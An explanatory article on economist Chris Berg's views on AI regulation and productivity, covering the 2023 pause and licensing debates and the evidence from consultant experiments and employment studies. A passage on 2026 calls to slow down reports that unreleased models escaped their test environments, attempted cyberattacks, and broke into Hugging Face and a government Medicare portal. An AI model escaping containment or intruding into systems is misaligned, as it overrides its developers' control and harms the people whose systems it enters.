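# Chris Berg's public commentary on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

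## Who Chris Berg is and what he has said about AI, and where

Chris Berg is a professor of economics at RMIT University in Melbourne who writes about regulation, technological change and civil liberties. Since 2023 he has argued that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request) will make workers more productive, and that governments should be slow to regulate it. Most of his commentary is about large language models, the generative systems that learn from very large amounts of text and are used in products such as ChatGPT. He has made his case to university researchers, a state parliamentary committee and viewers of a lobby group's livestream, and in 2026 he published a book on the subject.

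Berg held firm views about regulation long before he wrote about AI. His commentary on AI draws on more than a decade at a free-market think tank, followed by several years studying blockchains.

### Career and affiliations

Berg has a bachelor's degree in history and politics from the University of Melbourne and a doctorate in economics and finance from RMIT. According to his profile at The Conversation, he was a senior fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs, a Melbourne think tank that campaigns for free markets and smaller government, from 2004 to 2017. He then became an adjunct fellow there. He also wrote columns for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the national public broadcaster, and for Fairfax Media, then the publisher of The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald. The fullest outline of his career is in *Chris Berg*, a short biography from the International Center for Law &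 Economics, an American think tank that works on regulation.

He moved to RMIT as a postdoctoral fellow in 2017 and that year co-founded its Blockchain Innovation Hub, which he co-directed through 2024. He also co-founded and directed RMIT Digital3, a research centre on digital technology and the economy. He was promoted to professor as he was starting to write about AI. He signed an article as associate professor in June 2023 and a submission as professor that December.

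Much of his work is with governments. Trinity College, a residential college in Melbourne, says in its biography *Professor Chris Berg* that he has appeared before more than twenty government and parliamentary inquiries. Between 2019 and 2022 he sat on the advisory committee and then the steering committee of the Australian Government's National Blockchain Roadmap, and he co-chaired its working group on identity and credentials.

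The Trinity College biography describes Berg as "one of Australia's most prominent voices for free markets and individual liberty". The same phrase appears in *Chris Berg*, a profile on a website of the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. The profile lists "over-regulation" first among his subjects. The shared wording suggests that Berg supplied it, and if so, it is a fair guide to how he presents himself.

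RMIT University's *Professor Chris Berg* credits him with thirteen books, including a defence of privacy on classical liberal grounds (2018), *The New Technologies of Freedom* (2020) and *Artificial Intelligence: A Classical Liberal Approach* (2026). Classical liberalism is the political tradition that favours individual rights, private property, markets and limited government. RePEc's *Chris Berg*, a page in a database of economics research, lists journal articles from 2015 to 2020. Three are about blockchains, and the others cover European data-protection law, behavioural "nudges", Australian free-speech law and the history of Australia's bank deposit guarantee. Berg studies rules, and he relies on other people's experiments for evidence of how much AI raises a worker's output.

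The affiliations most relevant to his views on regulation are the Institute of Public Affairs and the Australian Taxpayers' Alliance, a lobby group for lower taxes where he has been an academic fellow. The Alliance hosted the 2025 livestream on which he discussed AI, so he was speaking among allies. He has a smaller interest through his university work. Allen, Berg and Lane (2023) told the state parliament in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* that Digital3 offered a short course on generative AI for business, so the centre has some stake in businesses adopting the technology.

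Anyone who knew Berg's earlier career would have expected his conclusion about AI, so a reader learns little from the conclusion alone. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but what matters is how good his reasons are and whether they depend on anything particular to AI.

### From blockchains to generative AI

Berg's academic field is institutional economics, the study of how rules, contracts, firms and customs shape what people produce and exchange. Its main tool is the idea of transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them.

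A leaking pipe shows how these costs work. Mending it might take a plumber half an hour. Before that, the householder has to find a plumber, read reviews, ring round for quotes and check whether the price includes parts. If the pipe leaks again a week later, the householder has to get the plumber back or try to recover the money. None of this effort mends the pipe, and if there is too much of it, the householder may just put a bucket under the leak. Trade licences, review sites, standard contracts and small-claims tribunals all reduce these costs. Employment does too. A landlord with three hundred flats will probably find it cheaper to employ a plumber than to hire one for every leak. Economists have used the same reasoning since the 1930s to explain why firms exist.

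A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, designed so that no single owner can quietly alter it. It can also run "smart contracts", programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, for instance by releasing a payment once both sides confirm that a job is done. Software could, in principle, take over some of the work that people now leave to banks, registries and courts. In their 2019 book *Understanding the Blockchain Economy: An Introduction to Institutional Cryptoeconomics*, Berg and his RMIT colleagues Sinclair Davidson and Jason Potts treated the blockchain as a new way of organising exchange, alongside firms, markets and governments.

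Generative AI may lower the same costs, since a language model can draft the householder's request, compare the quotes and read the small print. Allen and his co-authors list lower transaction costs and the reorganisation of economic activity, as well as faster work, among the likely benefits of generative AI. They make this point in one sentence and refer the committee to a 2023 working paper on language models and agency costs, which Berg wrote with Potts and two others. Agency costs are the costs of making sure that someone acting on your behalf serves your interests rather than their own, such as the cost of supervising staff.

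The second link ran the other way, with AI giving blockchains a new use. Another 2023 working paper by Berg, Davidson and Potts, *Institutions to Constrain Chaotic Robots*, starts from the fact that language models are unpredictable. The higher-education news site Future Campus sets out their reasoning in *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain 'chaotic robots'*. A model that can run an office worker's email could save a lot of time, but it may also invent things or misread its instructions, so it can't safely be given unrestricted access to systems that need to be secure. They propose that users write down what a model may and may not do as a smart contract, and that the model act only through that contract. Different groups of users could keep different rules on different blockchains.

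They prefer this to a regulator because a regulator can decide case by case, whereas the code applies the same terms every time. They also call language models the "killer app" for smart contracts, though they run a blockchain research centre and so have an interest in that conclusion. A smart contract can stop a model from paying an unapproved account, but it cannot make the model's emails accurate or its advice good, and much of what worries people about language models is the quality of what they write. Still, the paper is an early sign of Berg's later position on AI policy. In it, they accept that the technology has a real problem and look for the remedy in rules that users choose for themselves.

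The economic concept of a general purpose technology, one that can be used and built on across most industries, also recurs in Berg's commentary. Allen and his co-authors apply the term to generative AI. Electricity is the standard example. The people who first wired buildings for lighting could not have predicted the appliances and factory layouts that would later depend on it. Allen, Berg and Lane conclude that the benefits of such a technology are hard to identify early, partly because nobody yet knows what it is for and partly because the gains are spread thinly across the economy and over many years.

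That is a reasonable account of how such technologies spread, but it makes Berg's predictions hard to test. If the gains arrive late and are spread thinly, weak productivity figures in the first few years neither refute nor support him. The uncertainty also applies to harms, because if the uses of a technology can't be foreseen, some of its misuses can't be foreseen either.

### The documents, and how far each can be trusted

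The items that can be firmly connected with Berg are few, and they differ a good deal as evidence of what he thinks.

The most direct source is *Generative AI is a tool for productivity*, an RMIT University article of 2 June 2023 under Berg's name, which came out of a workshop for researchers the week before. It is in his own words and partly personal. He describes typing the crudest version of an idea into ChatGPT to get past writer's block. He wrote the article to help academics use the tools, and it doesn't discuss regulation. It is the only confirmed item from before the 2026 book that he signed alone, so his views in those years on what governments should do about AI appear only in texts he wrote with others or in other people's accounts of what he said.

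The New South Wales submission of December 2023 belongs to the first group. It lists three names alphabetically, with Aaron Lane as the contact author. Berg put his name to the whole submission, so it is fair to hold him to its position on regulation, but not to quote a particular sentence as his, since any of the three may have written it.

An earlier submission is harder to attribute. In May 2023 a committee of the federal parliament opened an inquiry into generative AI in education, and Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) gives 14 July as the deadline. The Parliament of Australia's list of submissions attributes one, with a supplement, to "RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub Researchers" and names no individuals. Allen, Berg and Lane later called it "our submission". In Parliament of Australia's *Opportunities as educational tool*, the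 committee credits the RMIT group with the observation that generative AI can help authors get past writer's block without taking over the writing. Berg had made much the same point in his June article, which is slight further evidence of his involvement. He probably contributed to the submission, but that is an inference.

Berg discussed AI in a livestream on 21 August 2025 with John Humphreys, chief economist of the Taxpayers' Alliance, and the economist Gene Tunny, who reissued the AI discussion as an episode of his podcast, Economics Explored. In Queensland Economy Watch's *AI, Productivity, and "Infinite Intelligence"* (2025), Tunny writes that Berg cited studies that found productivity gains of 17 to 45 per cent for white-collar workers. The podcast's page for the episode, *AI's Economic Disruption*, gives the figure as "up to 40%". Berg may well have mentioned several studies, so the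 two written summaries need not conflict, but neither is a safe basis for saying exactly what he claimed.

Tunny also mixes in his own opinions. He writes that the Australian government has "thankfully" resisted pressure for heavy regulation, and two sentences later he reports that Berg welcomed the government's stance, so a hurried reader could easily credit both to Berg. Berg's exact wording can be confirmed only from the recording.

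The 2026 book should be the best source, since it sets out his position at length. Booksellers' descriptions are a poor substitute because they show a book's topics and position but not the author's reasoning or answers to objections. Foyles' listing for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gave 15 July as the publication date, describes a classical liberal view of how AI should be governed and what it will do to the economy. Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, adds a chapter outline and also credits Berg with *Institutional Acceleration* (2025), a co-authored book that treats AI as one of several digital technologies changing how economies are organised.

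| Date | Outlet | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2023 | RMIT University | Signed article | How researchers can use generative AI |
| 2023 (deadline 14 July) | Parliament of Australia | Group submission without individual names | Generative AI in education |
| 2023 | Working paper, covered by Future Campus | Joint paper | Blockchains as a control on language models |
| 2023 | Working paper | Joint paper | Language models and agency costs |
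| 12 December 2023 | Parliament of New South Wales | Joint submission by Allen and colleagues | Errors, bias, jobs and competition in generative AI |
| 2025 | Cambridge University Press | Co-authored book | AI among other digital technologies |
| 21 August 2025 | Australian Taxpayers' Alliance | Livestream, summarised by Queensland Economy Watch and Economics Explored | AI, productivity, jobs and regulation |
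| July 2026 (listed date) | Book trade, listed by Foyles | Book | A classical liberal view of AI |

The table contains no newspaper or magazine articles, although Berg was a columnist for years and may have written some about AI. One search each of The Conversation and the Australian Financial Review found nothing by him on AI, but a single search can easily miss an article. The Australian and the archive on Berg's website have not been searched.

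## Berg's case against precaution, pauses and licences

Before his 2026 book, Berg's fullest confirmed statement on AI regulation was the submission he wrote with Darcy Allen and Aaron Lane for the New South Wales parliament in December 2023. In it, they respond to two proposals from earlier that year, one to pause the training of the most powerful models and the other to require their developers to hold a licence.

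### The pause letter and the licensing proposal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,300 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Information Age's *Experts Demand a Time-Out in the AI Race* (2023). Some of their concerns were familiar, such as misinformation and the automation of jobs. The most serious, according to The Conversation's *Calls to regulate AI are growing louder*, was that AI might outsmart people, make them obsolete and take control of civilisation.

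The signatories wanted safety protocols that would make new models "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. People could have kept using ChatGPT, and companies could have kept building products with it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a permanent regulator to a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023. He said a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed him a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Microsoft was a large investor in OpenAI, so two of the companies with the most to gain from AI were asking the government to control who could develop it.

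Researchers at Berg's university, RMIT University, disagreed about how to respond. Three of them, not including Berg, commented in the university's *AI industry leaders call for more regulation*, published three days after Altman's testimony. Dana McKay, who studies how people use technology, wanted regulation quickly. She argued that AI learns from data that mostly reflects the needs and biases of wealthy, white, English-speaking men, and that people on low incomes have little chance of fighting a system that works against them. Her example was Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. She suggested sending AI companies through a national body of ethicists, taxing their revenue much as governments tax cigarettes, and considering criminal liability for directors.

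Nataliya Ilyushina, who works on automation and labour markets, called strict regulation premature. She put the immediate productivity gain for knowledge workers at 40 per cent and warned that excessive rules could push businesses to move work overseas. She thought governments should regulate proven harms, and only after a cost-benefit analysis. Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences, thought regulation was critical but wanted a moderate approach, because neither the promises nor the doomsday scenarios were certain to come true.

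Ilyushina belonged to Berg's Blockchain Innovation Hub and co-wrote the 2023 working paper on agency costs. Her comments resemble the position he signed that December, but they are hers alone. In further comments for RMIT University in January 2024, she warned that too little regulation can cause market failure, with cybercrime and other risks holding back businesses and harming individuals.

Web searches have found no press article by Berg on the letter or on Altman's proposal.

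### The submission to the New South Wales parliament

Allen and colleagues cite the pause letter as an example of "widespread calls" to slow generative AI, which they attribute to the precautionary principle. The term usually means that governments should restrict a new technology until people understand its risks. Allen and colleagues define it more critically, as giving too much weight to a technology's "current tangible harms" and too little to its potential benefits. One of their sources is *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), in which the American policy writer Adam Thierer argues that innovators should be free to experiment.

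Their definition makes precaution a mistake, since nobody defends giving something too much weight. Supporters of the principle describe it differently. Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, quotes a well-known 1998 wording that calls for precautionary measures even if cause and effect "are not fully established scientifically". Reset.Tech, a group that campaigns on technology policy, asked the Australian government to build precaution into how it identifies AI risks and to avoid voluntary codes. A government could do both without halting the technology.

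The rest of the submission addresses four common worries: hallucinations, bias, work and competition. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that a language model produces. Allen and colleagues attribute the problem to a misunderstanding of what the technology is for. A search engine finds existing documents, whereas a language model composes its reply piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next from patterns in the text it learned from. If a lawyer asks for a precedent, the model may produce a fake case name that looks right because it resembles real ones. Allen and colleagues regard such a "prediction engine" as a tool for creativity and argue that the unpredictability behind its errors also makes it useful. They say users should become more sceptical, check answers by other means and apply their own expertise.

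This is a fair description of the mechanism, although unpredictability is only part of the cause. A model set to always choose the most likely word will give the same answer to the same prompt, and that answer can still be false. Their claim about purpose is harder to accept. In their passage on competition, they mention Microsoft's search engine Bing as built on the same model as ChatGPT. A company that puts a language model into a search engine is offering it as a source of facts. A user's scepticism also does little to protect other people. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a job applicant, the applicant may never see the conversation.

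Allen and colleagues argue that critics measure models against a perfectly unbiased AI that nobody can build. Models absorb prejudices from their training data. Developers can correct some of them by having people rate the model's answers, but the raters have prejudices too. Allen and colleagues therefore ask "biased compared to what?" and want users to compare a model with the realistic alternatives and decide which biases they can tolerate for the task at hand.

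The comparison is right, because an employer who refuses to sift applications with a biased model may leave the sifting to a manager who is more biased still. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic adviser, recommends a similar test in *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, which tells regulators to ask whether a use of AI raises the risk of serious harm "compared to the counterfactual". But the Commission then has regulators check whether existing law deals with the risk, and extend the law if it doesn't. Allen and colleagues leave most of the decision to the user. In hiring, the user is the employer, but the applicant is harmed by a wrong answer, which is close to McKay's complaint about Robodebt. An applicant who meets one prejudiced manager can also try elsewhere, whereas a widely used model can repeat the same prejudice across thousands of employers.

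They answer the worry about work by predicting that AI will replace tasks more than jobs. Their direct argument against licensing concerns competition. They describe rivalry between the underlying models, between general products such as ChatGPT, and between the many applications that other companies build on top. They expect large closed models to exist alongside a rich variety of open-source ones, which outsiders can use and modify. They warn that licensing risks "regulatory lock-in and capture". Lock-in means that rules written for an immature technology stay in force after the technology has changed. Capture means that regulation comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Either could concentrate the industry and favour closed models over open ones.

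They do not reject all regulation. They say "thoughtful regulation" should protect consumers and society while leaving room for many kinds of model, but they do not describe any such rule, so a legislator reading the submission would learn mostly what to avoid.

### Delay and irreversible loss

The four topics do not include catastrophic risk, the main reason for the pause that Allen and colleagues criticise. The committee had already heard about that risk. Two months earlier, the Campaign for AI Safety's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023) had advocated halting the advance of certain AI capabilities. Good Ancestors Policy, a charity that works on threats to humanity's survival, also made a submission to the inquiry. In *NSW AI Inquiry*, a short account of that submission, the charity fears the reverse of the error Allen and colleagues describe: that the prospect of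 economic growth could impair a government's judgement when the time comes to regulate.

Many academics thought the risk of human extinction from AI did not deserve attention. When the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warned of it, four researchers commented in RMIT University's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, and three were dismissive. One of the three, Given, still wanted urgent regulation of present harms such as biased screening of job applicants. Allen and colleagues do not discuss the extinction risk.

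Their criticism of precaution therefore does not apply to much of the letter. The signatories most feared something that had not happened, so they can hardly have been giving too much weight to present harms. The signatories may have overrated a speculative danger, but that is a different criticism, which requires an argument about the danger.

Such an argument would have to compare the cost of a pause with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying stronger models costs a country $20 billion a year in lost benefits, so a six-month pause costs $10 billion, and that a permanent loss of control over AI would cost it $20 trillion. The pause is then worth having if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 0.05 percentage points, because 0.05% of $20 trillion is $10 billion.

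| Fall in the probability of the loss (illustrative) | Expected loss avoided | Net value of a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | −$8 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $10 billion | $0 |
| 1 in 200 | $100 billion | +$90 billion |

The two sides could argue about every figure here, but they disagree mostly about the first column, which shows how much the pause would reduce the danger rather than how large the danger is. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely may still oppose a pause because they expect laboratories to spend the six months preparing larger training runs and then carry on as before. A pause may also appeal to someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely, if the time would produce better safety tests.

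Berg could reasonably reply that if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny, unverifiable probability of it would justify stopping almost anything, so those who want a delay should have to give evidence that it would help. The signatories' standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" is also so demanding that a six-month pause could easily have lasted years. But the pause would have done less harm than the submission's general praise of AI might suggest. The trial with consultants that Allen and colleagues cite as evidence of productivity gains used GPT-4, which would have stayed available during the pause.

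Irreversibility also matters to Ilyushina's advice to regulate only proven harms. A column in The New Daily (2023) compared AI with banking and described the history of bank regulation as "mopping up after disasters". Governments can learn from banking disasters because they can rescue banks and repay depositors. They could not learn this way from a permanent loss of control over AI, which is why BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, from the University of New South Wales, argues for pausing before a possible "point of no return".

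### How a licence could protect incumbents

The argument about regulatory capture is stronger, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of catastrophe. The economist George Stigler made it famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose an AI licence costs $10 million a year in testing, reports and lawyers. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The large company can also lend its experts to the regulator, which may then write standards that match what the company already does.

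Licensing poses a further difficulty for developers of open-weight models, whose learned parameters are public. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines. Altman wanted an agency that could withdraw licences. Doing so could take a closed model out of service, but it would not remove copies of an open model already in circulation. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse to license open models at all, which is the outcome Allen and colleagues feared.

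Exemptions would answer part of this objection. Altman's proposal applied only above a threshold, and Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* also limits its proposed regulation to the most powerful models. A high threshold would exempt nearly every start-up that builds applications, as well as smaller open models. Allen and colleagues do not consider a threshold, although they cite a report of Altman's testimony. Their worry about lock-in would remain, because a threshold that covers only the best models one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later unless somebody keeps raising it.

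Exempting open models whatever their strength would be harder to defend, because the exemption would now cover models near the frontier. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kristian Stout reported in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models from early that year. Kimi K3 also supports the prediction that strong open models would compete with closed ones. But that happened without the licences Altman had proposed, so it does not show what effect they would have had.

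Supporters of licensing can reply that training costs already limit frontier AI to a few firms, and that outside checks are worth some loss of competition. Bank licences make depositors safer, even though they make it hard for new banks to enter the market. Not all supporters of licensing own AI companies, either. Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, called for it as secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, whose members gain nothing from shielding OpenAI. But a licence can protect incumbents even if most of the people who campaigned for it were sincere.

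### The calls to slow down in 2026

The dispute resumed in 2026, when more company insiders asked for restraint. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* links their calls to incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In one, 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also entered a non-public Australian government Medicare portal.

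These incidents do not show how likely a permanent loss is, because people recovered from them, but they do make the 2023 letter's main fear less speculative. A model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into a government system is a current and tangible harm, even by the submission's own standard.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. At the illustrative $20 billion a year, a 90-day wait would cost about $5 billion, which would be justified if the wait reduced the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000.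 However, each new generation of models could bring another wait.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Allen and colleagues raised the same objection to licences three years earlier, and parts of Amodei's plan are open to it. But a critic who wants to show capture has to identify which rule would keep out which competitor. Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can. The waiting period, however, would fall on whichever developer has just made a much stronger model, probably a leader such as Anthropic, and rivals abroad or below the threshold would gain ground if they did not have to wait.

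Berg has made no known comment on the employees' letter, Amodei's plan or Sacks's charge. According to the description of his 2026 book at Schweitzer Online, he favours polycentric governance (rule-making by many overlapping public and private bodies) "over precautionary control". The book's listed publication date was six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

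## Berg's claims about productivity and jobs, and the evidence for them

Berg's case against delay assumes that delay has a large economic cost, so it depends on how much AI adds to what people produce. His claims about that have grown. In 2023 he wrote mostly about what a language model could do for an individual user, and by 2025 he was comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution.

### A tool for people who know their work

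In his June 2023 article for RMIT University, Berg described generative AI as a "bottom up" technology that workers try on their own tasks before their managers have a plan for it. He therefore thought colleagues would have to teach each other how to use it. He expected the change to come suddenly, because Microsoft had promised to build GPT-4 into its Office programs by the end of the year, which he thought would be "like a bomb going off in every workplace".

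He suggests three ways researchers can use a model. It can be a mentor that answers questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. It can be an analytic tool that, for example, helps write an economic simulation the researcher lacks the time or skill to program, so that a bad idea takes little effort to test and discard. It can also help with writing, as it did when he had writer's block.

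Berg tells researchers to check what a model produces, because they are responsible for anything they publish under their names. He writes that the tool "works best when we know what a correct output should be". People using his chatbot mentor may struggle to do this checking, because learners often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The mentor draws only on material the learner supplies, which would help, but a chatbot can misread that material too.

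Allen and colleagues apply this view of the technology to employment in their December 2023 submission to the New South Wales parliament, where they expect generative AI to replace "tasks not jobs". They describe working with it as "co-production", in which a person finds a problem worth solving, writes the prompt, judges the answer and tries again. They conclude that people will remain indispensable because each step takes knowledge of the particular job.

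*Large Language Models Reduce Agency Costs* (2023), the working paper by Potts, Allen, Berg and Ilyushina that the submission cites, is about the expense of supervising people who act for others. A publisher, for example, can't easily see how carefully a translator has worked, so it may pay an editor to check samples. The editor's fee is an agency cost, and so is the damage from any carelessness the editor misses. A language model could reduce both by checking every page cheaply, but it could also leave the publisher unsure how much of the translation is the translator's own work. Yang, Restrepo-Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption Dilemma and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, examined this problem among analysts who used GPT. Disclosure rules gave managers better information but did not significantly lower total agency costs, because managers undervalued the contribution of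 analysts who used the tool.

### The experiment with consultants

For evidence of higher productivity, the submission relies on an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They ran it with the Boston Consulting Group and 758 of its consultants. Each consultant first completed a task without AI, as a measure of ability. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

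About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more steps and worked 25.1 per cent faster. Human graders scored their answers more than 40 per cent higher. Allen and colleagues quote these figures and describe the gains as "across-the-board".

The other half advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the study in the journal *Organization Science*. They report that 84.5 per cent of consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4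 and training.

Allen and colleagues leave this result out, although the working paper's abstract reports the average fall of 19 percentage points. They take their three figures from One Useful Thing, the newsletter of Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, who wrote "Now, let's add in the nuance" immediately after giving them.

The omitted result bears directly on Berg's main safeguard. Most consultants could solve the brand case without AI, so they were the kind of users he thought the tool worked best for, yet many still accepted a wrong answer. Training in prompts did not protect them. The trained group may even have done worse, though the evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is fairly weak. Graders who did not know the right answer also found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when the advice was wrong, so a manager reading one would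 have had more trouble spotting the mistake.

The published version puts the average improvement in quality at 32 per cent, not 40. The researchers had also tested the shoe tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could do them well, so the experiment measures how much AI helps with work it is already good at. Neither the shoe tasks nor the single brand case shows how much of a consultant's week consists of such work, and a case that GPT-4 failed in 2023 may be easy for a 2026 model.

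Other studies also find gains, though mostly smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of customer support in which AI raised productivity by 15 per cent. Less experienced staff gained up to 30 per cent and the most skilled gained almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, found that AI sped up the work and improved its quality by 18 per cent.

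In the shoe project, too, consultants who had scored below average on the first task improved more than the others, by 43 per cent compared with 17 per cent. This can be consistent with Berg's view that AI works best for people who can recognise a correct answer, though it seems to contradict it, because a novice gains most when the model is right but an expert is more likely to notice when it is wrong.

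### "Effectively infinite intelligence"

By the August 2025 livestream, Berg was making larger claims. According to Gene Tunny's summary in Queensland Economy Watch, Berg argued that AI could raise productivity more than any technology since the Industrial Revolution. He cited gains of 17 to 45 per cent for white-collar workers and described AI as "effectively infinite intelligence". He also argued that highly educated professionals might face more disruption than low-skilled workers, because AI is good at writing and analysis.

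Berg still believed that workers would adopt AI from the bottom up, according to Economics Explored. But his claim now covered a whole economy rather than a worker's tasks, and he put more emphasis on disruption. The 2023 submission had reassured legislators that robots would not take jobs "en masse". Two years later he named a group of workers who might be hit hard, although professionals can face considerable disruption without losing their jobs.

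Tunny objected that AI can synthesise existing knowledge, whereas true intelligence involves solving new problems. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the objection no longer holds. But "infinite" is still the wrong word for an economist to use, because running a model costs money and most production needs other inputs. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses would still be short of nurses and beds.

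### From a task to an economy

Because of the same limit, a 40 per cent gain on some tasks isn't a 40 per cent gain for a country. A rough estimate of the national gain multiplies three numbers: the share of working hours spent on tasks AI can help with, the share of those hours in which people use it, and the gain when they do.

Suppose 30 per cent of hours go to suitable tasks, workers use AI in 40 per cent of those hours, and it raises their output in the hours they use it by 40 per cent. The overall gain is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.048, or 4.8 per cent.

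| Illustrative case | Suitable hours | Use of AI in those hours | Gain when used | Gain for the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with everything and everyone uses it | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Moderate use | 30% | 40% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Moderate use, smaller gain | 30% | 40% | 17% | 2.0% |
| Little use | 30% | 7% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Nearly full use | 30% | 90% | 40% | 10.8% |

Even a 4.8 per cent gain requires demand for all the extra output. If a firm needs only as many reports as before, a 40 per cent gain cuts an hour's work to about 43 minutes. Across the economy, that would free 3.4 per cent of working hours and, if people used the time for their other work, raise output per hour by about 3.6 per cent. Either gain would be a one-off rise that might take years, not annual growth. The 40 per cent in the submission is also a quality score, and a shoe proposal that graders mark 40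 per cent higher won't necessarily sell 40 per cent more shoes.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission estimated that AI would probably raise Australian labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over ten years, with considerable uncertainty. That is close to the moderate case, but only because of the numbers chosen here. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, is more sceptical in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). He cites studies in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for less than 5 per cent of working hours, and labour productivity rose by less than 1 per cent. Multiplying 5 per cent of hours by 17 per cent, the bottom of Berg's range, gives a similar figure of 0.85 per cent.

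Gal expects the full effect to take decades, as it did with computers and the internet. He mainly criticises OpenAI's projection that AI could add A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. That is about 4 per cent of an economy of roughly A$2.8 trillion, so OpenAI and the Commission disagree more about when the gain will come than about its size.

Surveys suggest that many users of AI have yet to see productivity gains. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms, 67 per cent of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31 per cent of the users, or about one firm in five overall, had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais 2026). In Australia, one in three of the 300 employees studied by the national science agency, CSIRO, reported no productivity benefit, according to AAP's *AI not a ‘straightforward’ fix for ailing productivity*.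 Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Treasury portfolio, wrote in Startup Daily's *Only 7% of Australian businesses broadly use AI. That should worry us* (2026) that only 7 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI broadly.

Berg can answer that all three numbers in the multiplication can rise. Better models can help with more tasks, and firms may reorganise around them, as factories did around electricity. This argument is reasonable and fits his work on institutions better than the experimental figures do. But it is a forecast about what firms will do, and experiments on individual workers can't confirm it.

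### Who has lost work so far

The best-known evidence on employment comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. So far, that supports the prediction Berg signed in 2023.

Young workers are the exception. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in less exposed occupations. This is a relative gap, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the most exposed would have fallen from 100 to about 89. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

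Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January, when the gap was 16 per cent, that it was a mistake to blame AI. The gap has since widened. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so any fall in hiring before then must have had another cause.

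In Startup Daily, Leigh also cites recent research finding that French companies adopting AI were selling more and hiring more, even in occupations once thought vulnerable to automation. But companies that are already growing may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the extra hiring. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that existing studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

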